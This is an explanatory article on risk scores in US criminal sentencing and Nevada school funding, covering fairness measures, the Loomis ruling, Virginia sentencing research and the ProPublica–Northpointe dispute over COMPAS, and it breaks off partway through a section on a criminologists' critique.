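# Risk scores in criminal sentencing and school funding: the disputes over discrimination and the search for counterfactual tests of fairness

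## What a risk score is and how it can treat groups differently

A risk score is a number that ranks people by their estimated chance of some outcome, such as a new arrest or a failure to graduate. Courts in many parts of the United States consult a risk score called COMPAS, sold by Northpointe (now Equivant), when they set bail, pass sentence or consider parole. Since 2023, Nevada has used another, the GRAD score, to decide which pupils bring their schools extra money. Both uses produced large differences between groups, and people dispute whether those differences were discrimination. Much of the disagreement is about which of a few simple fractions to look at and how much any of them can prove.

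### From past records to a score

Statisticians build a risk score from old records in which the outcome is known. Suppose a state's files cover 1,000 men aged 25 with two earlier arrests, and 300 of them were arrested again within two years. The next man who fits that description gets an estimate of 30%. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness in machine learning, describe the best possible score as a lookup table of this kind, with an entry for every combination of facts. No real file is big enough to fill such a table, since most combinations turn up once or never. Statisticians therefore fit a formula to the records, or have a machine-learning program do it, to fill the gaps.

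Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) explains the method by comparing it to car insurance, where companies track which kinds of driver make claims and set premiums accordingly. Infinite Campus' *Early Warning*, a manual page for school staff from the maker of the GRAD score, gives a similar explanation, saying that the system compares a pupil's record with the past records of similar pupils. WestEd (2025), a research organisation that studied Nevada's scheme, says the system uses about 70 facts about each pupil, covering academic performance, attendance, behaviour and economic stability.

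An estimate of 30% describes the 1,000 men as a group and does not identify the 300. The printed number may not be a percentage. COMPAS gives a rank from 1 to 10 within a comparison group of offenders, so a 4 means that about 60% of that group look riskier and 30% look less risky. Northpointe warns in its guide that a low rank for violence would not necessarily mean a low risk if the comparison group consisted of very violent people. GRAD scores run from 50 to 150 and, unlike COMPAS ranks, lower scores mean greater risk.

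The records also limit what a score can predict. A court cares about future crime, but its files record arrests, so a score built from them predicts arrests. Arrests depend on where the police look as well as on what people do, a problem that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* discusses at length.

### From a score to a decision

To act on a score, someone usually picks a threshold. People on the risky side of it get the label "high risk" and the rest get "low risk". (There can be more than two labels. On its main risk scales COMPAS counts 1 to 4 as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.)

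The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. A false positive is a person labeled high-risk for whom the outcome did not occur, and a false negative is a person labeled low-risk for whom it did. Suppose the score is the actual probability, p, that the outcome will occur, and let *a* be the harm from a false positive and *b* the harm from a false negative. The expected harm is (1 − p) × *a* for a high-risk label and p × *b* for a low-risk label, so the high-risk label does less expected harm when p is greater than *a* / (*a* + *b*). The threshold is one half if the two mistakes are equally bad, and three quarters if a false positive is three times as bad as a false negative.

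The risk threshold for acting can also be very low. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) use the example of diabetes, where a screening test is a small nuisance and an undetected illness is a serious harm. They take 1.5% as the risk above which patients typically gain from a test. In criminal justice, there is no agreement on how to weigh the harms. Detention can badly harm a defendant's family and neighbourhood, while release puts some risk on other people. More data cannot settle how to weigh these harms, which *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) treats as a substantive question in its own right.

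Budgets set thresholds too. An agency that can help only a limited number of people ranks everyone and helps those at the top of the list. *Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018), which presents a toolkit for auditing scores, describes this as the usual situation in public policy. Nevada's statute, for example, defines at-risk pupils as the 20% of pupils most in need of help to graduate and lets the State Board choose the measure, as quoted in the Nevada Department of Education's *The Use of GRAD Score to Identify At-Risk Weighted Funding*. The Nevada Independent reported that the resulting cut-off was a GRAD score of 72.

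A person or a rule then makes the decision. In court, the score is one input for a human expert who makes the overall decision, as Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) observe in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Northpointe also supports professional judgment alongside the score in its guide. That discretion can create group differences of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites a 2019 study by Albright, which found that judges who could depart from score-based bail recommendations were more likely to impose cash bail against the recommendation when the defendant was Black. Nevada's funding rule leaves no such discretion. According to the Nevada Department of Education's *Pupil-Centered Funding Plan*, every pupil at or below the cut-off counts as at risk for funding purposes. The human choices came earlier, when legislators fixed the share, the board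 picked the measure and a company built the score.

### Four fractions from one table

Take 100 invented defendants. Each has a label, and two years have passed.

| | High-risk label | Low-risk label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New arrest | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| No new arrest | 7 | 63 | 70 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of the whole group for whom the outcome occurred, here 30 of 100, or 30%. The false positive rate is the share of people with no new arrest who had the high-risk label, here 7 of 70, or 10%. The false negative rate is the share of people with a new arrest who had the low-risk label, here 12 of 30, or 40%. The positive predictive value is the share of people with the high-risk label who had a new arrest, here 18 of 25, or 72%. In these terms, "positive" refers to the outcome being predicted, even when that outcome is bad.

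People often use the wrong denominator. Dividing the 7 false positives by the 25 people labeled high-risk gives the false discovery rate, 28%, rather than the false positive rate, 10%. (The Stanford Encyclopedia entry defines the false positive rate as the first of these, against normal usage.) A judge with a high-risk file wants to know how often that label is wrong, so the judge needs the 28% figure. A defendant who is certain he will stay out of trouble wants to know his chance of getting the label anyway, and for him 10% is the better figure. Hinsch (2026) makes the same point in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, using the example of an airline passenger who knows he is not carrying a bomb and security staff who do not know this.

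Moving the threshold changes almost every figure in the table, even though the defendants and their scores stay the same. Suppose the court lowers it so that 20 more people get the high-risk label, 6 of whom had a new arrest. The false negative rate falls from 40% to 20%, the false positive rate rises from 10% to 30%, and the positive predictive value drops to 24 of 45, about 53%.

Calibration concerns the scores themselves, before anyone draws a line. A score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score have the same observed rate of the outcome, whatever their group:

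Score of 7: new arrests for 55 of 100 people in group A (55%) and 110 of 200 people in group B (55%).

The match has to hold at every score, not just at 7. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2016) uses this definition, which she takes from educational and psychological testing. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan also require that a score of 0.55 correspond to a rate of exactly 55%. Calibration doesn't limit how many people from each group get each score, so the scores can be perfectly calibrated even when one group is concentrated at the top of the scale and the other at the bottom.

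### Protected attributes and proxies

A protected attribute is a characteristic on which the law restricts unequal treatment. In the United States the list includes race, sex, religion, disability and place of birth. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights adds language, political opinion and property, among others. Some uses of a protected attribute are still allowed. Hinsch notes, for example, that insurers may charge young drivers more because young drivers make more claims.

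Lawyers distinguish disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute, as a court would if it added two points to the score of every Black defendant. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule burdens one group more than another without sufficient justification, as when an employer uses a strength test that few women pass for a job that needs little strength. The justification matters as much as the gap, but researchers often leave it out of their definitions. Chouldechova uses "disparate impact" for any penalty policy with an unintended and disproportionate adverse effect on a group, so a finding of disparate impact in her sense doesn't settle whether the policy meets the legal definition.

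COMPAS does not take race as an input, but this does not rule out disparate treatment, because other inputs can act as proxies for race. In the broadest sense, a proxy is any input that carries information about a protected attribute. The standard example is the postal code. Because American housing is segregated, a lender can infer something about an applicant's race from their postal code, and a model that uses the code may reject mostly the same people as a model that uses race openly. Inputs that each reveal little can also reveal much more in combination. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out that a visit to one particular website is only slightly more common among women, but a whole browsing history is enough to guess a person's sex fairly well.

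Leaving out the protected attribute and doing nothing more, a policy known as fairness through unawareness, therefore removes little information from a rich set of records, and sometimes it does harm. When Chohlas-Wood and colleagues left race and ethnicity out of their diabetes model, the score was no longer calibrated, because close to 2% of Asian patients with an estimated risk of 1.15% had diabetes. With the threshold at 1.5%, nearly 14% of Asian patients would have missed a test that they could expect to benefit from.

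Philosophers disagree about how much the word "proxy" should cover. On one account in the Stanford Encyclopedia, an input is a proxy only if it predicts the outcome solely because it tracks the protected attribute. Postal codes would not count, since they also track wealth and income. On a rival account, the postal code is a proxy for race because past housing discrimination helped to produce the link between them. Neither account is a fully satisfying basis for a ban. The first would still allow postal codes, the example that made people worry. The second requires a historical inquiry into each input, and a ban on proxies in the broad sense would leave very few inputs.

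### Whom an error hurts

In sentencing, a high-risk label is a burden, so a false positive harms the person who receives it. Chouldechova calculates the effect under a deliberately crude policy that gives one penalty to everyone labeled low-risk and a larger one to everyone labeled high-risk. Among people who do not reoffend, the gap between two groups' average penalties equals the difference between the two penalties multiplied by the difference between the groups' false positive rates. Suppose the sentences are 12 and 24 months and the false positive rates are 10% and 30%. People in the second group who would not have reoffended then serve 2.4 months more on average than their counterparts in the first. Judges do not follow labels this mechanically, so the formula is better read as a description of how a gap arises than as an estimate of its size.

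In school funding, the opposite error does the harm, because the at-risk label brings money. A pupil who is labeled but would have graduated anyway loses nothing. A false negative, a pupil who will not graduate but isn't labeled, loses out because the school gets no extra money to help them. The same arithmetic applies, using the false negative rate. If each labeled pupil brings $1,000, and the score misses 40% of the pupils in one group who will not graduate but only 20% of those in another, then such pupils bring in $200 less on average in the first group. Saleiro and colleagues advise auditors to worry mainly about false positives when an intervention can hurt people and about false negatives when it mostly helps them.

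This contrast is slightly oversimplified. A false negative in court can mean a new victim, and under a fixed quota like Nevada's, a false positive in school gives a place to a pupil who would have graduated anyway instead of one who needed it. Errors are also harder to count in schools. If a pupil is labeled at risk, gets a tutor and graduates, the label counts as a false positive, even though the pupil might not have graduated without the tutor. Risk scores estimate the outcome with no intervention, as *Triage Score* (2026) stresses, and contain no information about how a person would respond to one.

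### When is a difference discrimination?

Suppose members of one group get the high-risk label twice as often as members of another. More of them may actually go on to commit crimes. Or both groups may behave alike, but police patrol one group's streets more heavily and so make more arrests there. Or the difference in crime may be real, but caused by poverty that earlier discrimination produced. These situations are very different morally, and probably legally, but they could all produce exactly the same table. The fractions above can't distinguish between them, because they are calculated only from the labels and recorded outcomes, not from what caused either.

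Some people still think one of the fractions is enough. Hinsch argues that a scoring procedure is non-discriminatory if its predictive values are equal across groups, and he treats unequal error rates as part of a separate question, whether the resulting distribution is just. But his argument assumes reliable data, and in the second situation above the data are unreliable. Other writers put the error rates first. Researchers defined a third test, counterfactual fairness, in 2017, after the COMPAS dispute and before Nevada's. It depends on what the same person's prediction would have been if their race or sex had been different, which no table of outcomes can show.

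## Risk scores in sentencing and the Loomis case

Probation and parole officers used risk scores for decades before judges did. *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010), in which the Indiana Supreme Court allowed such scores at sentencing, begins its history of them in the 1970s, when Wisconsin's Department of Corrections designed a system to rank offenders by risk and by the services they might need. Officers used these kinds of tools to decide how closely to supervise someone and what treatment to offer. A judge's sentence is also supposed to punish and deter, and a forecast of future arrests has little bearing on what someone deserves for a past crime.

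### Scores enter the courtroom

Virginia was the first state to build a risk score into its sentencing guidelines so that low-risk drug and property offenders could avoid prison, according to *Judging Risk*, a law review article on how the state's judges use the score. In 1994 the legislature abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent offenders, so the state needed prison beds. The legislature set a goal of diverting 25% of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison, using a risk score to select them.

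Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, describe the version that Virginia launched statewide in July 2002. The state's sentencing commission took a sample of 1,500 nonviolent offenders, looked at which of them had a new felony conviction within three years, and gave points to the facts that went with one. Being under 30 added 13 points, while five or more earlier incarcerations as an adult added only 9. Gender, employment and marital status also counted. If the total fell below a cut-off, the judge's cover sheet had a ticked box recommending an alternative punishment, which the judge could ignore. On paper, this score could only help a defendant. (A separate score for sex offenders could only hurt. High scores raised the top of the recommended sentencing range by 50%, 100% or 300%.)

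Indiana's judges got risk scores from probation departments. Anthony Malenchik had pleaded guilty to receiving stolen property and admitted to being a habitual offender. His judge mentioned his high score on a widely used questionnaire, the Level of Service Inventory-Revised, and sentenced him to six years, with two suspended. The Indiana Supreme Court upheld the sentence because other evidence supported it. It held that a score is neither an aggravating nor a mitigating circumstance and should not determine the length of a sentence. Judges may, however, use it to decide how someone serves the sentence, including whether to suspend part of it. The questionnaire's developers had written in its manual that it was "never designed to assist in establishing the just penalty". The rule also prevented defendants from using low scores as a mitigating circumstance. The Indiana Office of Court Services'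 *J.S. v. State* (2010) summarises a case decided the same day in which a man wanted his relatively low score to count in his favour.

The length of a sentence is hard to separate from the manner of serving it. Suspending two years of a six-year sentence leaves its official length unchanged, but the offender spends two fewer years in prison.

In 2014 the law professor Sonja Starr criticised evidence-based sentencing as a "scientific rationalization of discrimination" in the title of a *Stanford Law Review* article. She pointed out that if a score counts gender, men will always get higher scores than "otherwise-identical women", a passage the Wisconsin Supreme Court quoted in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). She also objected to inputs such as employment and education, which are correlated with race. The same year, Eric Holder, then US Attorney General, supported using risk scores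 to plan prisoners' return to society but warned against using them in sentencing. He feared that counting a defendant's education, socioeconomic background or neighbourhood would undermine the principle that a sentence should fit the person's own conduct.

Malenchik had made a similar complaint about family troubles and economic status. The Indiana court answered that state law already required presentence reports to cover these subjects. But a judge who reads about a defendant's poverty can treat it as a reason for mercy, while poverty used as a risk factor in a score can only count against the defendant.

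### COMPAS

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Northpointe designed it to help corrections departments place and manage offenders and plan their treatment, and Wisconsin's department adopted it statewide in 2012. An assessment draws on the defendant's criminal file and an interview. It covers needs, such as housing, work and treatment for substance abuse, and produces three risk scores, for misconduct before trial, for reoffending in general and for violent reoffending.

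Each score is a decile, a rank from 1 to 10 within a comparison group. The scores depend mostly on criminal history and less on facts that can change, such as drug use and criminal friends. Eric Loomis's report listed 21 questions and answers, which showed 12 earlier arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. Race is not an input. Northpointe treats the formula as a trade secret and does not disclose how much each answer counts.

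COMPAS is machine learning only in a loose sense. Stevenson and Doleac explain that almost all risk tools in criminal justice are weighted checklists. Each fact earns points according to how strongly it correlated with rearrest or reconviction in old records, and the score is the total. The weights come from data, as in any statistical regression, but a checklist can't pick up complicated interactions between facts. Northpointe's secrecy makes it hard to say exactly how COMPAS compares. Any extra sophistication seems to add little accuracy, because other researchers have matched its performance with formulas that use two facts, while COMPAS has access to 136.

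The same is true in Virginia. In the *Online Appendix* to a later version of their study, Stevenson and Doleac (2023) trained a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, on far more information than Virginia's checklist uses. When one offender who was later convicted of a new felony is compared with one who was not, the checklist gives the first a higher score 57.9% of the time, and the random forest does so 59.1% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%. These figures are low partly because the offenders were all fairly similar, which makes them harder to rank.

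### Loomis's sentence

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, said that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it and said he had driven the car only afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The prosecutors agreed to drop the other three but had them "read in", which let the judge consider them at sentencing.

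The presentence report showed Loomis as high risk on all three COMPAS scales. It also included a caution that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender goes to prison. The prosecutor cited the scores anyway. Judge Scott Horne ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk tools, which together suggested to him that Loomis was "extremely high risk to re-offend". Horne sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five under supervision, out of a possible seventeen and a half in total.

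Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that a court using COMPAS does not know whether the tool compares a defendant with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. Horne replied that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. The court of appeals passed the case up to the Wisconsin Supreme Court, which unanimously ruled against Loomis on 13 July 2016.

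### Secrecy, group data and gender

Loomis brought his claims under the right to due process, which includes a right to be sentenced on accurate information. He argued that he could not check the accuracy of a score with a secret formula. He relied on *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which a judge had imposed a death sentence partly based on information that the defence never saw. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley, writing for the Wisconsin court, found the comparison imperfect because Loomis had the same COMPAS report as the judge, so he could check the 21 answers and argue that the scores were wrong. This check is fairly weak, since a defendant can object if the report lists 12 arrests and he had 10, but he can't dispute how many points each arrest adds without knowing the number.

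The court also found mixed evidence on whether COMPAS was accurate in general. A 2012 New York study found its accuracy satisfactory. In 2007, reviewers in California had found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending there, but a later study in the state found that the general scale met the conventional standard and the violence scale did not. Wisconsin had not completed a study of its own population. Bradley also noted that the news organisation ProPublica had reported two months earlier that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as higher risk more often than white defendants, a finding Northpointe disputed.

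Loomis next argued that a score based on groups denied him an individual sentence. The court partly agreed, saying that a sentence determined by the score would raise due process problems. It cited a warning from Wisconsin's own corrections department that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and past failures under supervision will score medium or high for violence even without ever having committed a violent offence. But it held that the score could still help a judge who also considered everything else. The department expected its staff to disagree with the score in about 10% of cases, and the court expected judges to use similar discretion. The court's position has some merit, because judges also reason from groups. A judge who thinks that a man with 12 arrests will fail on probation is relying on experience with similar men, although the judge, unlike the score, can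 be asked to explain the reasoning.

Loomis also objected to the use of his gender. Because the formula was secret, the two sides could not agree on how COMPAS used it. Loomis said COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor. The State said that men and women took the same assessment, and that COMPAS then ranked each person against others of the same gender.

This claim depends on whether the same man would have scored differently as a woman, and the two accounts imply opposite changes in his score. If being male adds points, Loomis would have scored lower as a woman. If COMPAS ranks people within their own gender, he might have scored higher. Suppose his answers looked riskier than those of 75% of men and 95% of women, which could easily happen if men in the comparison group have longer records. He would then score 8 as a man and 10 as a woman.

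The court didn't decide which account was right. It held that using gender made the scores more accurate, because men reoffend more often than women and a tool that ignored this would misclassify both. It added that Loomis had not shown that Horne relied on gender. But a score can be more accurate because it treats the same person differently as a man and as a woman, so accuracy doesn't answer the counterfactual question. Loomis had cited *Craig v. Boren* (1976), in which the US Supreme Court rejected statistics about young men's drinking as a justification for an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 and men only at 21. But that case concerned equal protection, a separate constitutional guarantee that Loomis had not invoked.

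Answering the question also requires specifying whether the woman has the same criminal record as the man. Starr's "otherwise-identical" woman does, but a woman with Loomis's upbringing might never have been arrested 12 times.

### What the court required

The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS when diverting low-risk offenders from prison, deciding whether someone could live safely under supervision and setting the terms of that supervision. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor on supervision. They must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Any presentence report with COMPAS scores has to state these limits and warn the judge that:

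- Northpointe has kept secret how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, Wisconsin has not completed a validation study of its own, and such tools need constant monitoring and updating.
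- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections departments, not for sentencing.

The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) pointed out that COMPAS's developer had said much the same about the tool's purpose.

These rules are hard to apply to Loomis's own case. Horne mentioned the risk tools while ruling out probation, which meant prison. The court accepted Horne's later statement that the score had made no difference and concluded that he had given it "little or no weight". Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately to stress that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. The distinction is clear in principle, but an appeal court has little besides the judge's own account to show which of the two happened. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She also criticised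 her colleagues for refusing a brief from Northpointe, since they had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and received few answers.

In June 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The refusal was not a ruling on the merits, so *Loomis* binds only Wisconsin courts.

### What scores did to sentences in Virginia

Nobody can check Horne's statement by sentencing Loomis again without the score, but researchers can compare thousands of similar cases, as Stevenson and Doleac did for Virginia. They first compared offenders just above and just below the cut-off, who were nearly alike, although only those below it got the recommendation for an alternative punishment. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Judges therefore responded to the score, although they followed the recommendation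 in only 44% of the cases that had one.

The researchers compared how sentences changed after 2002 for offenders who were eligible for scoring and for those who were not. They found no net reduction in incarceration or sentence length. Judges had become more lenient towards low scorers and harsher towards everyone else, even though the policy only called for leniency. Reoffending did not measurably fall either. The journal version, Stevenson and Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), has the same conclusion.

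The sex offender score could only raise the recommended range, but sentences for rape fell by about 24% after its introduction. Several judges told the researchers that a low score made leniency feel safer, because they could cite the score if the offender committed another crime.

Age partly explains why the score failed to reduce crime. Young people reoffend more, so following the score means treating them more harshly, but judges tend to consider them less blameworthy. In the 2023 appendix, offenders under 23 received sentences about 23% shorter than older offenders with the same judge, risk score and recommended sentence. Even so, introducing the score made young offenders 4 percentage points more likely to be locked up, relative to older ones. In the 2019 simulations, this increase would have been 15 points if judges had always followed the score. In the later simulations, it was between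 8 and 16 points, depending on the sentences judges were assumed to impose.

The results on race are less clear. White defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to be classed as low risk than Black defendants with the same recommended sentence. Race was not an input, and the largest contributors to the gap in scores were earlier incarceration, employment, gender and marital status. The researchers found no evidence that the racial gap in actual sentences grew statewide, though they could not rule out an increase of up to 12% in Black defendants' relative sentence lengths. Their explanation is that judges were already sentencing Black defendants more harshly, so replacing some of their judgment with a score did not necessarily widen the gap.

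In the courts that responded most to the score, however, Black defendants' sentences rose by about 17% relative to white defendants'. This result comes from an exploratory subgroup analysis, so it deserves less confidence than the statewide one. Part of the increase came from the scores and part from judges treating Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. In the later appendix, Black defendants' sentences were also about 12% longer statewide after accounting for the risk score, the recommended sentence and the judge. In simulations where judges always followed the score, the effect on the racial gap in incarceration ranged from a fall of 2 percentage points to a rise of 3, depending on the assumptions, so the simulations don't settle whether removing discretion would help.

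A second Virginia study, led by Yi-Jen Ho, also points to discretion as a problem. It analyzed more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions and is described in Tulane University's press release *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*. Recommendations for alternative punishment helped low-risk offenders avoid jail, but judges rejected them disproportionately often when the defendant was Black. About 14% of offenders reoffended when the judge followed such a recommendation, compared with nearly 26% when the judge chose incarceration. Ho concludes that following the recommendations reduces reoffending, but these two figures alone don't show that, because judges may have incarcerated people who looked more dangerous for reasons not reflected in the score.

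### Where courts use risk scores now

No national count seems to exist for 2025 or 2026. The best available guide is a list that Stevenson and Doleac compiled in August 2023, which shows 27 states using some form of risk assessment at sentencing and six more where at least one county uses or permits it. The 27 include Wisconsin, Indiana and Virginia, along with California, Florida, New York, Ohio and Pennsylvania. Some entries rely on sources from 2014 or earlier, so a few may be out of date.

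States have different rules on using risk assessments in sentencing. By the time of *Loomis*, Kentucky required judges to consider risk assessment results, while Louisiana allowed some courts to use them. Iowa's Supreme Court accepted risk assessments as relevant information in 2019. The American Law Institute, an influential body of lawyers and judges, has encouraged a narrower use. Its 2017 revision of the Model Penal Code tells sentencing commissions to develop tools for identifying offenders who pose an unusually low risk, according to *Assessing Risk*, an article in the journal *Judicature*.

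Judges probably use the scores less than these lists suggest. In a survey of Virginia judges cited by Stevenson and Doleac, only half said they always or almost always considered the score for nonviolent offenders. One judge explained his lack of interest by comparing use of the score to visiting a psychic.

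## ProPublica against Northpointe, 2016

On 23 May 2016, seven weeks before the *Loomis* ruling, ProPublica published *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation of COMPAS whose headline called the software "biased against blacks". The article was about sentencing and linked to sentencing reports that contained risk scores. However, its statistics covered people in Broward County, Florida, who were scored around the time they were booked into jail, and the county used those scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The statistics therefore show how COMPAS rated Black and white defendants, but not how judges used the scores at sentencing.

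### Matching scores to arrests

ProPublica's companion paper, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, explains the method. The journalists picked Broward because it was a large county that used COMPAS before trial and because Florida has strong open-records laws. The sheriff's office gave them scores for all 18,610 people it had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They dropped assessments from parole, probation and other stages, which left 11,757 pretrial defendants.

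To find out what these people did next, the journalists downloaded around 80,000 criminal records, up to 1 April 2016, from the county clerk's website. They matched records to scores by first name, last name and date of birth, and used jail and prison records to work out when each person was free. Officials sometimes enter names and birthdays incorrectly, so some matches were wrong. In a random check of 400 cases, the error rate was 3.75%.

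ProPublica counted someone as a reoffender if a new offence led to a jail booking within two years. It took the two-year window from Northpointe's own guide, where the company says the score predicts a new misdemeanour or felony in that period. ProPublica did not count traffic tickets, charges for crimes committed before the assessment, or arrests for missing a court date. Courts do consider the risk of a missed court date when deciding on release, but COMPAS has a separate score for that risk, which the journalists did not analyse.

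The journalists then split the ten ranks into two groups, keeping 1 to 4 as low and merging medium and high into "higher risk". They compared errors for 7,214 people they believed they had enough follow-up on, including 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants.

### What ProPublica found

| | Black, higher risk | Black, low risk | White, higher risk | White, low risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New arrest | 1,369 | 532 | 505 | 461 |
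| No new arrest | 805 | 990 | 349 | 1,139 |

Among Black defendants with no new arrest, 805 of 1,795 had been labeled higher-risk, a false positive rate of 45%. The rate for white defendants was 23%. The false negative rate, the share of defendants with a new arrest who had been labeled low-risk, was 28% for Black defendants and 48% for white defendants.

The separate score for violent crime had a similar gap. In the methods paper, Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) report false positive rates of 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants. The score also predicted poorly overall, since only 20% of the people it marked as higher risk were arrested again for a violent offence.

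ProPublica wrote that the general score "correctly predicted an offender's recidivism 61 percent of the time". The 61% is the positive predictive value. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) calculates from the same table that overall accuracy, which also counts correct low-risk labels, was 65.4%. Accuracy was 64% for Black defendants and 67% for white defendants.

Different criminal records might explain the gap in error rates, so ProPublica also ran a logistic regression, which estimated defendants' chance of getting a medium or high score from their race, sex, age band and number of earlier offences, whether the current charge was a misdemeanour, and whether they were arrested again within two years. With the other factors held equal, Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, and 77% more likely to get a higher violence score.

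The 45% figure applies only to one kind of defendant. Take a man aged 25 to 45 who faces a felony charge and has no earlier offences and no later arrest. Under the published weights, his chance of a higher score is about 18% if he is white and 26% if he is Black, which is 45% more. For a man under 25 with five earlier offences who is otherwise the same, the chances are 76% and 83%, a difference of only about 10%. The regression also leaves out most of what COMPAS takes into account, such as work and drug use. If those factors differ by race, the regression will attribute their effect to race. It therefore shows that Black defendants scored higher than white defendants who were similar on the few factors it included, and the reason could be race itself or something the journalists couldn't see.

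### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe responded with a 37-page report. *Response to ProPublica*, a summary posted under the company's later name, equivant, "unequivocally" rejects the finding of racial bias. Northpointe mainly objected that ProPublica had used error rates that do not account for the difference in base rates. In the sample, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants had a new arrest.

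Northpointe preferred to measure how often each label turned out to be wrong among the defendants who received it. By ProPublica's own counts, 37% of Black defendants labeled higher-risk had no new arrest, compared with 41% of white defendants with that label. Among defendants labeled low-risk, 35% of Black defendants and 29% of white defendants had a new arrest. These gaps are much smaller than the gaps in ProPublica's error rates, and neither suggests that the labels exaggerated Black defendants' chances of arrest relative to white defendants'.

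The company also said that COMPAS was equally accurate for both groups, which was hardly in dispute. ProPublica itself had found that the software correctly ranked pairs of defendants by risk 62.5% of the time for white defendants and 62.3% of the time for Black defendants.

Northpointe's preferred test shows a problem in the Broward scores for sex, though not for race. ProPublica estimated that 47.5% of women rated high risk had a new arrest within two years, compared with 61.2% of men with the same rating. A high score therefore overstated women's risk relative to men's. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, but the county did not use it.

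In its published reply to the company's criticisms, ProPublica said it had taken base rates into account, partly by including later arrests in the regression. This corrects for base rates only partly, because two people with no new arrest can have had very different chances of being arrested, which a yes-or-no outcome doesn't capture.

ProPublica also pointed to its likelihood ratios, which compare how common a higher score is among people with a new arrest and among people without one. The ratio was 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants. ProPublica wrongly concluded that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. Its own table shows that 59% of white defendants with higher scores reoffended, compared with 63% of Black defendants. A likelihood ratio measures how much a higher score should raise an estimate of someone's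 risk. The estimate rose less for Black defendants but started from a higher base rate.

Northpointe objected that counting medium scores as higher risk inflates the false positive rate. ProPublica had relied on Northpointe's guide, which says that medium and high scores "garner more interest from supervision agencies". Larson and colleagues had also tried a stricter cut, counting only ranks 8 to 10, and the false positive rates fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. Northpointe was right that the rates depend heavily on the cut, but moving it did not remove the disparity. The gap shrank from about 21 percentage points to 11, while the ratio of the Black rate to the white rate grew from two to three.

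Most of the remaining charges were more technical:

| Northpointe's charge | ProPublica's answer |
|---|---|
| The journalists confused false positive rates with the share of higher-risk labels that were wrong. | They had reported the rates they meant to report. |
| The comparison of false and true positive rates was inconclusive. | It adds nothing to the question of whether higher scores fell unequally on the two groups. |
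| The regression was badly specified, because it predicts the score from a later arrest. | It was meant to detect a link between race and high scores, not to forecast arrests. |
| Accuracy differed between the samples used. | True, but one method could use people with shorter follow-up and the other could not. |
| The paper presented its ranking measure as "percent accuracy". | It never used that term, and Northpointe had itself called the measure "predictive accuracy". |
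| Some time periods in one analysis overlapped. | True for 4 of 10,985 people, with no effect on the results. |
| Officials may have ranked defendants against different comparison groups. | The analysis used the labels that defendants actually received. |

Northpointe also questioned whether the people in the sample were awaiting trial. ProPublica replied that the county's data recorded each person's legal status at the time of the assessment.

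### The criminologists' rejoinder

In September 2016, the journal *Federal Probation* published a harsher critique, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, by Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, one of whom worked for the administrative office of the federal courts. They said that they were not promoting COMPAS and did not endorse risk scores at sentencing. They worried that a flawed study would discredit tools that could help reduce the prison population.

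The first objection was that ProPublica had tested the score on the wrong people. Northpointe developed its recidivism scales for people under supervision after a conviction, and ProPublica had excluded the probation and parole cases. ProPublica replied that Broward County mostly used the scores before trial. That is a good answer with respect to the defendants, because the county was applying the scores to them regardless of what the designers had intended. But the focus on pretrial use also makes the Broward results weaker evidence about COMPAS in probation or in a Wisconsin courtroom.

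Flores and colleagues also argued that a difference in average scores isn't bias in itself. Following professional standards for testing, they checked calibration instead. They reanalysed the records of 5,278 Black and white defendants from ProPublica's data. Among defendants rated low, 35% of Black defendants and 29% of white defendants were arrested again. The rates were 56% and 53% for those rated medium, and 75% and 73% for those rated high.

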